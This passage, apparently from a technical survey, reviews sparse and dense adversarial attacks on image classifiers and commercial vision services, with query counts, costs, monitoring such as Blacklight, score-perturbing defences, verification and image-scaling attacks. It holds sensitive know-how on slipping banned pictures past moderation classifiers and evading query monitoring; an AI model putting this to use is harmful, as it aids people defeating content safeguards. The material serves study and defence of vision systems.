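Sparse-RS needs far fewer queries if it can alter more pixels. With a limit of 150 pixels, about 0.3% of the image, it fooled VGG-16 on every photograph the classifier had labelled correctly. The median was 25 queries, but a minority of difficult photographs raised the average to 171.

An attacker can also make the queries once and reuse the result. Croce and colleagues used 100,000 queries to design a single 50 × 50 patch, about 5% of the image, that makes VGG-16 return a chosen label when someone pastes it onto a new photograph. The two best versions of their search succeeded 70.8% and 72.9% of the time. Patches designed on ResNet-50 as a substitute model succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, so access to the target's scores was much more effective here than access to a different model's gradients.

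BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) uses failed pixel swaps to guide later ones, whereas Sparse-RS simply discards them. As Song and Jung describe it, the method takes its replacement pixels from a synthetic image and uses a Bayesian search to decide which positions to replace. The search estimates how useful each choice is and updates that estimate after every query, so even a failed combination improves the next guess. Because the synthetic image supplies a colour for every position, the attacker has to search only for positions. *BruSLeAttack* reports a higher success rate than Sparse-RS with the same number of queries, up to 10,000.

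RFPAR (2024) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent, a program that proposes which pixels to change and what colours to give them. The agent is rewarded according to how its edits change the model's scores. According to *SegPAR*, the method stores the best edit found so far. When the rewards stop improving, the attacker applies that edit, resets the agent and starts again from the altered image. The number of altered pixels therefore grows over successive rounds, while Sparse-RS keeps it fixed. Song and Jung note that RFPAR also works against object detectors, which find and label several objects in one image.

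All these methods compare scores from different queries, so a service can defend itself by making the scores unreliable. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying a model's raw scores by a random factor. Suppose a swap lowers the true margin from 0.50 to 0.45, but the service multiplies the first set of scores by 0.9 and the second by 1.1. The attacker sees the margin rise from 0.45 to about 0.50 and rejects a useful swap. The paper reports that this defence did better than other randomised defences against BruSLeAttack on ImageNet, with limits of 100 and 300 pixels. A positive factor doesn't change which class has the highest score, so customers still get the same label, but the defence also does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels.

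### When the service returns only labels

With labels alone, an attacker can't see the margin shrink, so label-only sparse attacks work backwards from a heavily altered image that the classifier already mislabels, restoring the original pixels for as long as the wrong label remains. To obtain a chosen label, the attacker can start from a photograph of that class, in which nearly every colour value differs from the original image.

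Suppose the original image shows a cat and the starting image is a photograph of a dog. The attacker copies a group of colour values from the cat photograph into the dog photograph and submits the result. If the classifier still returns "dog", the attacker keeps the change. If it returns anything else, the attacker undoes the change and tries another group. Over many queries, the picture turns into the cat photograph, except for the few values that keep the label at "dog".

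The attacker thus always has an image that fools the classifier, although it may still contain thousands of altered pixels when the queries run out. Sparse-RS never exceeds its pixel limit, but it may run out of queries without fooling the classifier.

Pointwise, an early attack of this kind, restores pixels greedily, keeping every restoration that preserves the wrong label. A single pass over a 224 × 224 photograph takes 50,176 queries if the attacker tests one pixel at a time. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) introduces SparseEvo, which represents each candidate as a list of ones and zeros, where 1 keeps an altered value and 0 restores the original. SparseEvo evolves a population of these lists to reduce the number of altered values while preserving the wrong label, so one query can test restoring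 many values at once. Vo and colleagues report that it needs significantly fewer queries than Pointwise, whether the attacker wants any wrong label or a specific one.

### What RLGPA adds

The best size for a group of restored values changes during the attack. Early on, most altered values are unnecessary, and restoring a large group usually leaves the wrong label in place. Later, most of the remaining values matter, and almost any large group contains one that the attack needs. RLGPA, by Zhou and colleagues, sets the group size as a share of the values still altered:

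group size = 0.002 × L / κ

L is the number of altered values left, and κ is 0.5, 1 or 2 for coarse, medium or fine groups. The groups contain 600, 300 or 150 values when 150,000 are left, and 4, 2 or 1 when 1,000 are left. The method can start by restoring the smallest changes, the groups with the largest average change, or the groups with the best record in earlier tests. Once a restoration succeeds, the method drops those values from the search, so the last rule in effect favours values that have been part of few failed restorations.

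A small neural network selects one of seven combinations of group size and ordering. After at most 32 queries, the program regroups the remaining values and the network selects again. The network learns from the number of values restored, and its training carries over to the attacker's next image.

Zhou and colleagues gave the three attacks the same query limits and compared them with two white-box attacks. The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs per type of attack. The paper reports the median share of colour values still altered, and the table converts this to an approximate count for a 224 × 224 image, which has 150,528 values.

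| Attack | What the attacker has | Values altered, any wrong label | Values altered, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Labels | 240 | 99,000 |
| SparseEvo | Labels | 350 | 1,050 |
| RLGPA | Labels | 60 | 510 |
| PGD₀ | Weights | 75 | 560 |
| σ-zero | Weights | 15 | 135 |

The label-only attacks were allowed 5,000 queries per image to produce any wrong label and 20,000 to produce a chosen one. RLGPA altered about as few values as PGD₀, which had access to the model's weights, but σ-zero altered only about a quarter as many. When the label was chosen, Pointwise still had two-thirds of the image left to restore after 20,000 queries. When any wrong label would do, Pointwise had a better median than SparseEvo, although SparseEvo altered less than 1% of the values on more images (87.5% against 80.0%). The advantage that Vo and colleagues report for SparseEvo therefore depends on the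 task and the measure.

The neural network contributes less than the method's full name, "reinforcement learning-guided granularity planning attack", suggests. In tests on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs with chosen labels, the full method left a median of 24.5 altered values. A version without learning, which always used medium groups and the record of earlier tests, left 25.5, and the difference is not statistically significant. Regrouping mattered much more, as the median rose to 128 when the groups stayed fixed.

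An attacker who uses the network has to train it first. When Zhou and colleagues reset the network for every image, the median was 122.5 queries. In a separate test on 20 images, attacking 40 other images beforehand reduced the median from 165 queries to 23, but those earlier attacks could take up to 80,000 queries in total, at 2,000 per image. An attacker with only one image to alter would do better to use the fixed rule instead.

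### What the scores are worth

RLGPA's results can be roughly compared with those of Sparse-RS because 50 pixels contain 150 colour values. On ResNet-50, Sparse-RS produced a robust error of 95.8% with 50 pixels and up to 10,000 queries. With at most 150 altered values, RLGPA succeeded on 76.5% of images after 2,000 queries and 89.0% after 5,000. SparseEvo succeeded on 21.5% after 5,000. An edit this small was once unlikely to succeed without access to the model's scores, but lacking them now makes much less difference if the attacker will accept any wrong label.

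The exact gap is uncertain because the 95.8% includes images that ResNet-50 already mislabelled, the two experiments used different photographs, and RLGPA can spread its 150 values over as many as 150 pixels. Zhou and colleagues decline to compare query counts with those of score-based attacks, because scores give an attacker much more information than a label does. RLGPA did worse on a Transformer, succeeding on 63.0% of images after 5,000 queries at the same limit.

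Access to the model's scores seems to save the most queries when the attacker can change many pixels. The median of 25 queries for 150 pixels was measured on VGG-16, and no label-only result comes close to it. RLGPA, allowed to change about 750 colour values (the number in 250 pixels), fooled ResNet-50 on 92.0% of images after 2,000 queries and on 99.5% after 5,000.

Getting the model to output a chosen label is still difficult without more information about the model. When limited to changing 150 colour values, RLGPA produced the chosen label on only 3.5% of images after 20,000 queries, for both ResNet-50 and the Transformer. Under the same limit, σ-zero, which uses the model's weights, succeeded on 60.5% of images for ResNet-50 and 57.5% for the Transformer. When the limit was 750 values, RLGPA's success rates were 75.5% and 73.0%, respectively.

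Both Sparse-RS and RLGPA edit the model input directly. On a real service, every trial image would have to reach the model unchanged, because an altered image gives misleading feedback about the edit.

### Training a model to resist

Developers can use the same attacks to make a model more robust. In adversarial training, they attack the model during training and teach it to label the altered images correctly. This requires an attack fast enough to run repeatedly, which is partly why Croce and Hein adapted PGD₀. They also found that training on dense changes of limited overall size gives partial protection against sparse ones.

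Croce and colleagues later tested how far such protection goes by running Sparse-RS against two CIFAR-10 networks trained on dense changes. Training limited the sum of the squared changes for the first network and the sum of the absolute changes for the second. When Sparse-RS could alter 24 of the 1,024 pixels, the robust errors were 85.7% for the first network and 81.0% for the second. When it could alter only 24 colour values, they were 63.4% and 38.3%. The second network did better against the colour-value attack because changes to 24 values add up to a total close to its training limit, whereas 24 whole pixels can change by three times as much.

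A model may also appear robust only because it was tested with a weak attack. Lukas Schott and colleagues, who introduced Pointwise, designed two MNIST classifiers to withstand several kinds of attack. Gradients require too much computation because each prediction involves a long optimisation, so they tested the classifiers with attacks that don't use gradients. With 12 altered pixels, Pointwise produced robust errors of 31% and 23%. Sparse-RS later produced 55% and 51% on 100 digits.

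### Proving that no few-pixel edit works

A verifier tries to prove that no permitted edit can change the label. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one for sparse edits. This is difficult because there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 digit, and each chosen pixel can take any brightness.

FocusBranch replaces the network's curved margin with a linear formula whose value never exceeds the true margin. Each pixel contributes to the formula separately, so the worst edit changes the pixels that can lower the total most. Suppose the formula gives the unaltered image a margin of 2.0, and the three most damaging pixels could lower it by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Altering two pixels can lower the formula's value to 0.4 at worst, so the true margin stays positive and the label cannot change. Altering three could lower the value to −0.1, but the label might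 still be safe because the true margin may be higher.

The verifier then splits the problem into cases by which pixels the attacker alters. If the three altered pixels must include the fourth one in the example, the worst edit lowers the margin by 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.9. That leaves a margin of 0.1, so this case is safe. Because each case allows fewer edits, the verifier can compute a more accurate formula for unresolved cases, and it splits them again if necessary. An exact but slow solver handles the remaining cases and either proves each one safe or returns an edit that changes the label.

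Deng and colleagues tested the method on 13 small networks. The table covers the 11 tested with three to six altered pixels, using 100 images per network from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing). They attempted a proof only when the network labelled the image correctly and an attack had not already found an edit that worked.

| Pixels altered | Images attempted | Images proved safe | Share of attempts | Share of all 1,100 images |
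|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 940 | 940 | 100% | 85% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% | 76% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% | 58% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% | 33% |

At five pixels, the best earlier verifier proved 375 of the same 740 images safe. The last column shows how much protection the networks have. The success rates for attempts look better because they leave out images already known to be vulnerable.

Five of the 11 networks were adversarially trained against sparse edits, and one of these was adapted from another network in the test. After this training, the number of images that the verifier could prove safe at six pixels rose from 13 to 29 for the adapted network. The number with no known successful edit barely changed, from 59 to 60, so there was little sign that the network had become harder to attack.

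Proofs are much harder for larger networks and colour images. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested ten photographs with three altered pixels. They attempted five proofs and completed four, in about five minutes each on average, using a server with four high-end graphics processors. They did not attempt 224 × 224 photographs, for which there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose the 50 pixels that Sparse-RS alters.

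A completed proof covers one image, one network and one limit on the number of changed pixels. A proof for six pixels doesn't rule out an attack that changes seven. Each new image a customer uploads needs its own proof, which a service could in principle attempt by running the verifier on every upload.

Another approach, randomised ablation, changes how the model makes a prediction. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels hidden at random, and the most common label becomes the prediction. If each copy keeps 40 of 784 pixels, five altered pixels are all hidden in about 77% of the copies, so the attacker can influence at most about 23% of the votes. The attacker then cannot change the prediction if the top label leads the second by more than 46 percentage points. Deng and colleagues note that such methods give strong guarantees, but that classifying many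 copies of every image takes much more computation. The classifier must also recognise an image from a small fraction of its pixels.

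## Commercial vision services: query limits, cost and monitoring

Commercial image-labelling services charge for each image, limit how many a customer can send per second, return only part of the model's output and can record every query. Researchers who attack a model on their own computers face none of these obstacles. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a sparse attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition. The attack lowered the services' confidence in the correct label with at most 400 queries and fewer than 50 changed pixels, but the paper reports examples rather than a success rate. Dense attacks have better-documented results against commercial services, some with only about 20 queries per image.

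### How GreedyPixel spends its queries

GreedyPixel combines a substitute model with score access to the target. The attacker first ranks the pixels by computing the gradient of the substitute's margin and adding up its absolute values over the three colours:

importance = |g_red| + |g_green| + |g_blue|

A pixel with gradients of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.8. This step takes no queries, because it uses only the substitute.

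The attacker then works down the list, testing changes to each pixel on the target. Each of the pixel's three colour values moves up or down by a fixed amount, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible changes. The attacker submits all eight images and keeps the one with the lowest margin, if that margin is lower than the current one. If none is lower, the pixel keeps its original colour. The search stops when the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

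Suppose the target labels a photograph "violin" with a margin of 1.20. The eight versions of the first pixel give margins between 1.04 and 1.25, so the attacker keeps the version that gave 1.04. The eight versions of the second pixel all give margins above 1.04, so the attacker leaves that pixel unchanged, having used eight queries without lowering the margin.

The attacker uses the substitute model only to choose the order in which to try the pixels. A poor substitute therefore wastes queries but can't make the attacker accept an edit that sets the attack back. An attacker who relies on transfer alone can't detect such edits.

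Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with BruSLeAttack, the Bayesian search for sparse edits, on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attack could use up to 20,000 queries per image and change pixels by any amount.

| Target | Images | GreedyPixel: success (average queries) | BruSLeAttack: success (average queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 100% (318) | 98.7% (367) |
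| VGG19 | ImageNet | 99.9% (477) | 99.3% (391) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 99.9% (980) | 98.0% (913) |
| ViT-Base (a Transformer) | ImageNet | 100% (1,620) | 98.6% (1,509) |

The comparison favours GreedyPixel because BruSLeAttack had a fixed limit of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet, while GreedyPixel could keep adding pixels. At eight queries per pixel, 980 queries cover about 122 pixels.

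The substitute also helps less than the method's design suggests. In a separate test on ResNet-50, each colour value could change by at most 4 levels out of 255, and the limit was again 20,000 queries. GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of images with its best substitute and on 54.9% when it tried the pixels in random order. Ranking the pixels with ResNet-50's own gradients raised the rate to 86.1%. Most of the benefit of ranking therefore depends on having the target's weights, and an attacker who has them doesn't need to query a service.

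Small changes also require many more queries. With the same 4-level limit, GreedyPixel needed up to 100,000 queries per image to fool ResNet-50 on 98.1% of images. Large changes need fewer queries but are easier to see. When 30 people looked at ImageNet pictures that GreedyPixel had altered without a size limit, they judged the changes invisible in 20 of 50, compared with 2 of 50 for BruSLeAttack.

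### The trials on Google and Amazon

For the commercial services, Wang and colleagues used a subset of ImageNet photographs and a limit of 400 queries. That limit allowed them to test 50 pixels, since each pixel takes eight queries.

The paper reports that the attack "consistently reduced the confidence score of the correct class", sometimes to zero. Its evidence is a figure with a handful of examples, and it does not give the number of photographs tested or the share on which the attack succeeded. A reader therefore can't tell whether the attack works on most photographs or only on those whose labels were already uncertain.

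Lower confidence is also a weaker result than a wrong label. If a service's confidence in "violin" falls from 0.95 to 0.70 and no other label overtakes it, software that reads only the top label behaves as before. The drop matters to a customer who acts only on scores above a threshold, such as a website that blocks an upload when the score for "weapon" exceeds 0.8.

Services commonly return a short list of labels and show no score for a label that drops off the list. A score of zero may therefore mean only that the model ranks the label just below the cut-off.

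The laboratory results suggest why 400 queries might lower a score without changing the label. GreedyPixel needed 980 queries on average to fool ResNet-50 and 1,620 to fool the Transformer. If the commercial models are about as hard to fool, most attacks would have run out of queries before changing the label.

The trials do have one advantage over most experiments with sparse edits, because the researchers sent their images to finished products and the altered pixels went through whatever decoding and resizing the services apply. The 2016 attacks on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google did not test the effect of these steps.

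### What a service keeps back

An attack like GreedyPixel needs the margin between the correct class and its nearest rival. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that Google Cloud Vision supplied little of this information at the time. The service chose among several thousand labels but published no list of them. It returned at most ten labels per image, and the number varied between queries. Each label came with a confidence score, but the scores did not add up to 1, so an attacker couldn't treat them as probabilities. Google Photos, a photo-storage app, showed labels without scores.

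Services also hide their preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues showed that an attacker can work out some common steps by experiment, but a few hundred queries for this would use up most of a 400-query budget.

These gaps hinder an attacker who wants a particular wrong label more than one who only wants to remove the right one. The right label is normally near the top of the first reply, so the attacker can watch its score fall from the start, but the score of a chosen wrong label is hidden until that label enters the list. For example, if an attacker wants a photograph of a rifle to be labeled "umbrella" and that label ranks 600th, an edit that lifts it to 200th doesn't visibly change the reply, so the attacker has no reason to keep the edit. The service also might not use the label "umbrella" at all.

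Removing the top label is also easier because any of several thousand others can replace it, and some of them probably score almost as high already. With so many labels, the replacement may mean nearly the same thing as the original. A change from "violin" to "string instrument" counts as a success in an untargeted test but would seldom matter to the customer.

The difference disappears when a service has only two possible labels. Ilyas and colleagues mention a Clarifai classifier that returned the probability that an image is unsafe for work. Lowering that score raises the score for the other label, and the attacker sees the full output from the first query. Such a filter is therefore more exposed than a general labelling service.

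Ilyas and colleagues got round the hidden scores with a dense attack that works backwards, much like the label-only sparse attacks on ImageNet classifiers. The attacker starts with a photograph that already receives the chosen label, so its score is visible. The program then blends in the original picture a little at a time, while adjusting the image to keep the chosen label in the list. To find useful adjustments, it estimates a gradient from pairs of noisy images:

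gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] × u

Here u is a pattern of random noise, σ sets its strength, n is the number of patterns and P is the score of the chosen label. If adding a pattern gives a higher score than subtracting it, the estimate moves towards that pattern. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction in which to change the whole image, without testing each pixel separately.

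When the service returns no scores, the program adds random noise to several copies of the current image and averages the chosen label's rank across them. An image that keeps the label despite the noise is probably further inside that class, so the average rank can replace the missing score.

The researchers used Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, to measure the effect of the missing information, with a randomly chosen wrong label for each photograph. No colour value could change by more than 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 13 levels.

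| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Hiding everything except the top label raised the median number of queries by a factor of more than 200. Ilyas and colleagues also used their method for what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision.

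### Dense attacks on the same services

Later dense attacks on commercial services mostly aimed to remove the correct label. SimBA, which Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2019, succeeded on 70% of 50 images after 5,000 calls to Google Cloud Vision. Another team introduced BASES in 2022. Wang and colleagues describe it as combining an ensemble of substitute models with query feedback. GreedyPixel uses the same two sources of information but applies them one pixel at a time.

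DPAttack, introduced by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, needed far fewer queries and no scores. It shifts every colour value up or down by the same amount and searches for a pattern of shifts that changes the label. It computes a starting pattern from how brightness varies across the image, without any queries. It then reverses the direction of whole groups of values at once, keeping a reversal if a smaller shift can now fool the service.

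The researchers tested it on four labelling services with photographs from ImageNet and compared it with ADBA, the strongest earlier attack in their other experiments. The table shows results with a limit of 0.05, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Service | ADBA: success (average queries) | DPAttack: success (average queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (28) | 100% (19) |
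| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) |

With the limit doubled to 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on 97% to 100% of images, using 16 queries on average. A shift of 0.1 changes every colour value by about 26 levels, which people may well notice.

GreedyPixel used up to 20 times as many queries on Google Cloud Vision as Liu and colleagues' attack, had access to scores, and has no published success rate there. An attacker who can upload a file and wants only to remove a label would do better to change every pixel slightly. Sparse edits make more sense for an attacker who can alter only a small part of the picture. The comparison is little evidence about attacks that aim for a chosen label, since Liu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks on the services and acknowledge that targeted ones are harder.

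### Time and money

How long an attack takes depends first on the provider's rate limit. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) collected the limits of three face-recognition services in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. Clarifai's prices in 2018 started at $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. The table applies these limits and prices to GreedyPixel's 400 queries, the 10,000 that Sparse-RS could use on each photograph, and the 40,400 evaluations that the original one-pixel search could take for each target label.

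| Limit or price | 400 queries | 10,000 queries | 40,400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face, free: 20 a minute | 20 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | 33 hours 40 minutes |
| Face++, basic commercial plan: about 3 a second | 2 minutes | 56 minutes | 3 hours 44 minutes |
| Azure Face, paid: 10 a second | 40 seconds | 17 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Amazon Rekognition, slower regions: 25 a second | 16 seconds | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
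| Amazon Rekognition, faster regions: 100 a second | 4 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Clarifai's 2018 price, ignoring the first 2,500 | $0.96 | $24 | $97 |

The table shows only rough magnitudes, because providers revise their limits and prices, and limits for face recognition may differ from those for general labelling. If the first 2,500 queries are free, the costs fall to $0, $18 and $91.

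The times also assume that the attacker can send queries as fast as the service allows, but many searches need each reply to choose the next image. If each reply takes half a second, 10,000 queries in sequence take about an hour and 23 minutes, even if the service allows a faster rate. GreedyPixel can send the eight versions of a pixel together, which shortens the wait.

Spending $97 and an afternoon is not much of an obstacle for someone who wants to get one forged document or banned picture through. The cost matters more for a large collection, because most searches start again for each image. At the 2018 price, attacking 1,000 images would cost $24,000 at 10,000 queries per image, $960 at 400 and $48 at 20.

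An attacker who wants a specific label and sees no scores still needs a lot of queries, money and time. The median in the 2018 experiment was 2.7 million queries for one image, which would cost $6,480 at the same price and take 75 hours at ten queries a second.

The business harmed by the attack may not be the one that receives the queries. Many websites could rent the same labelling service, and an attacker with their own account can run the search there and upload only the finished picture to the target website. The website then receives one ordinary upload, and only the provider can notice the hundreds of trial images.

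### Watching for near-identical queries

An attacker searching for an adversarial image submits the same picture repeatedly with small changes, which leaves an unusual query record. Security researchers call a defence that keeps track of earlier queries "stateful". One of the best known is Blacklight, from 2022.

Blacklight computes hashes (short codes) from overlapping stretches of an image's colour values. Identical stretches give the same hash, so the service can compare images without storing them. It flags a query that shares enough hashes with an earlier one. Liu and colleagues used the official settings for ImageNet, which are stretches of 50 values and a threshold of 25 matches.

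Eight dense label-only attacks were run against a Transformer protected by Blacklight, with up to 100 queries per image. Blacklight caught five of the six older attacks on every image and the sixth on 95%. On average, it detected them after between 2 and 11 queries. It caught the two versions of DPAttack, in their ordinary form, on 78% and 76.5% of images. On most of the other images, DPAttack changed the label before Blacklight had seen enough similar queries, so a very short attack can escape detection.

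Blacklight's design suggests that it should recognise sparse attacks easily, although these rates do not cover them. Each colour value lies in at most 50 stretches, so changing one pixel affects at most 150 of the roughly 150,000 stretches in a 224 × 224 image. The eight images that GreedyPixel submits to test versions of a pixel therefore share at least 99.9% of their stretches. Even two images that differ in 50 pixels share about 95%. Dense attacks change nearly every value at each step, which gives Blacklight less to match, but it still caught most of them.

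Liu and colleagues also report that a modified version of their attack was never detected, so this kind of monitoring may be less reliable against an attacker who knows about it.

Honest customers can also trigger such a system. A security camera may send hundreds of frames of the same empty car park, and a shop may upload a product photograph several times after small corrections. A higher threshold reduces these false alarms but allows an attacker more queries before detection. The provider also has to decide how to respond to an alarm, since blocking a paying customer by mistake does harm too.

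A service can instead inspect each image separately, which requires no record of earlier queries. Wang and colleagues tested such a detector on CIFAR-10, with its threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images. It caught 81.9% of the images in which BruSLeAttack had altered 10 pixels, but only 31.5% of those altered by GreedyPixel. In that test, however, GreedyPixel continued past the first wrong label until it had used all 20,000 queries. That is enough to process each of the 1,024 pixels twice, so its edits may have been far from sparse.

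A false-alarm rate of 5% would be hard to manage on a large service. If a service received a million images a day and 100 of them were adversarial, the detector would catch about 82 of those but also flag about 50,000 harmless images. Roughly one flagged image in 600 would be a real attack.

Monitoring queries does not stop an attack that relies on transfer alone, but such attacks often fail. Wang and colleagues found that three of them succeeded on 8.0%, 16.1% and 19.5% of images in tests on ResNet-50 with changes of at most 4 levels.

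### Returning misleading scores

A service can make its scores less useful to attackers without having to detect them. Random logit scaling randomizes the scores, but an attacker can sometimes average out the randomness by submitting the same image several times.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image, which leaves nothing to average out. Their Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) leaves the model alone and changes only the probabilities that the service returns. For each image it tries to solve this problem:

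minimise ∇f · ∇f̃, with Σ|y − ỹ| ≤ 0.5

Here y is the list of true probabilities and ỹ is the list the customer receives. f and f̃ are the margins between the two leading classes in the true and returned lists, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The product of the two gradients is lowest when they point in opposite directions, so an attacker who follows the returned scores moves away from a wrong label. The second condition limits the total change in the probabilities. An exact solution is impractical, so GCD approximates it and corrects the result if the top label has changed.

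GreedyPixel and BruSLeAttack both compare scores from different queries, so misleading scores can make them discard useful edits.

Javeri and colleagues tested GCD and several other defences against BruSLeAttack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

| Defence | What it does | BruSLeAttack's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.78% |
| Input noise | Adds slight noise to the image | 82.90% |
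| Output noise | Adds noise to the raw scores | 68.60% |
| AAA | Reverses the local trend of the scores | 66.78% |
| Random logit scaling | Multiplies the raw scores by a random factor | 51.77% |
| GCD | Steers the scores away from the true gradient | 38.59% |

GCD halved the sparse attack's success rate, but it worked better against dense attacks, cutting the success rate of one from 87.76% to 4.15% and of another from 98.97% to 14.53%. Of the six attacks in the CIFAR-10 test, the sparse one had the highest success rate against GCD.

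The paper's theory offers a likely explanation. For very small random steps, the chance that the attacker misjudges an edit is at least the angle between the two gradients divided by 180°. An angle of 50°, common in the paper's ImageNet measurements, gives at least 28%. But the guarantee weakens as the steps grow. Sparse attacks move whole pixels across much of their range, and for changes that large the returned scores may again reflect the true effect of the edit. The researchers did not test a sparse attack on ImageNet, so it is unclear how well GCD protects larger photographs.

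Two strategies designed to overcome defences of this kind were tested using a dense attack on a Transformer trained on ImageNet. The better strategy succeeded on 30.12% of images against GCD, 36.19% against random logit scaling and 40.53% against AAA. One of the two averages out randomness, which GCD doesn't have, so an attack designed around GCD's rule might do better against it.

The defence adds about 15% to the time the model takes to answer. It also makes the scores less accurate for every customer. A true result of 0.60 for "cat", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.15 for "fox" could come back as 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, because those changes add up to 0.5, the nominal limit. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs the total change averaged 0.58, slightly above that limit and higher than for any other defence measured. The changed scores don't affect customers who read only the top label. But a website that sends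 uncertain cases to a human reviewer would get a confident score for an image the model was unsure about, and so would not send it for review.

Like random logit scaling, GCD does nothing against label-only attacks such as DPAttack.

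## Uploaded files: what compression and resizing do to a few altered pixels

A website that screens uploaded pictures for banned content usually decodes each file and shrinks the picture to the classifier's input size, and often compresses it again, before classifying it. A user trying to get a banned picture past the classifier controls every pixel of the upload but none of these steps. Averaging a large photograph down to the input size nearly cancels a change to a single pixel, and JPEG compression can weaken an isolated altered pixel and spread the change to its neighbours. An attacker who knows the steps can design edits that survive them, but those edits usually cover blocks of pixels instead of scattered dots.

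### Shrinking a large photograph

A 4000 × 3000 photograph has 12,000,000 pixels, while a typical model input has 224 × 224, or 50,176. If the software shrinks the photograph by averaging, each pixel of the model input is the mean of about 239 source pixels. Suppose the attacker changes one source pixel from black to white, which is a change of 255 levels. The mean then moves by:

255 / 239 ≈ 1.07 levels

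Changing one source pixel by 100 levels moves the mean by 0.42 of a level, and rounding to a whole number can erase that change. Some services shrink the shorter side to 256 pixels and then crop. Each pixel of the model input then covers about 137 source pixels, and changing one of those from black to white moves the input pixel by 1.9 levels.

The attacker can still change a pixel of the model input completely by changing all 239 source pixels behind it. Reproducing a 50-pixel edit this way means changing about 12,000 source pixels. That is the same 0.1% of the image, but someone viewing the photograph at full size would see 50 small rectangles, each about 18 pixels wide and 13 high.

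Uploading a lossless file that is already 224 × 224 pixels avoids the averaging only if the service does not alter it. A service that sets the shorter side to 256 pixels would enlarge the file and blend neighbouring pixels, so the attacker would need to upload 256 × 256 pixels and keep the edits out of the border that the crop removes. The small file also has less than half a per cent of the photograph's pixels, which is a drawback for someone who wants other people to see the banned picture.

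### Resizing methods that skip pixels

Some resizing software does not average all the source pixels. The nearest-neighbour method copies one source pixel for each output pixel and, as *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates, discards most of the others. Some versions of bilinear resizing blend only the four source pixels closest to each sampling point, however large the photograph is.

| Upload and method | Share of source pixels read | Effect of one black-to-white edit on the model input |
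|---|---|---|
| 4000 × 3000, averaging | 100% | About 1 level |
| 4000 × 3000, bilinear from four pixels | 1.7% | 64 to 255 levels for the best-placed pixel of the four; none for a pixel that the software skips |
| 4000 × 3000, nearest neighbour | 0.4% | 255 levels for a pixel that the software copies; none for the rest |
| 224 × 224, no resizing | 100% | 255 levels |

With nearest-neighbour resizing, a change to one random pixel has a 1 in 239 chance of reaching the classifier. But an attacker who knows which pixels the software copies can deliver a 50-pixel edit by changing just 50 of the image's 12 million pixels. Those changes are far harder to see than the same edit in a small picture.

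Skipped pixels also allow a different kind of attack. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues showed how to make an image that turns into another image when software shrinks it. *Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting such images, notes that the attack worked on the scaling functions of widely used deep-learning frameworks, and gives the example of a picture of a sheep that becomes a wolf. The attacker starts with a source image S and a target image T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies:

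scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

The attack is simple when the software uses nearest-neighbour resizing. The attacker replaces the 50,176 source pixels that the software copies with the pixels of the target image, and leaves the other 99.6% unchanged. At full size, the photograph still shows a sheep, with a faint grid of specks.

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) reports that the default settings of some common systems were vulnerable to image-scaling attacks, and describes how a moderation system can mark a picture as harmless while people see restricted content in it. The attacker needs to know the input size and the scaling method but nothing about the classifier, which correctly labels the downscaled picture it receives. The attacker therefore does not have to search for influential pixels, and making the classifier more robust does not prevent the attack.

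*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* reports that Quiring and colleagues traced such attacks in 2020 to scaling algorithms not processing all pixels equally. A service can fix this by averaging over every source pixel, which also weakens sparse edits in large uploads.

The alternative is to detect the attack. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* describes two methods that compare the upload with its shrunken version, since the two show unrelated content after an image-scaling attack. One method counts how often each of the 256 brightness levels occurs. A sparse edit would barely change these counts, because 50 altered pixels are only 0.1% of the model input.

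### One bright pixel in a JPEG file

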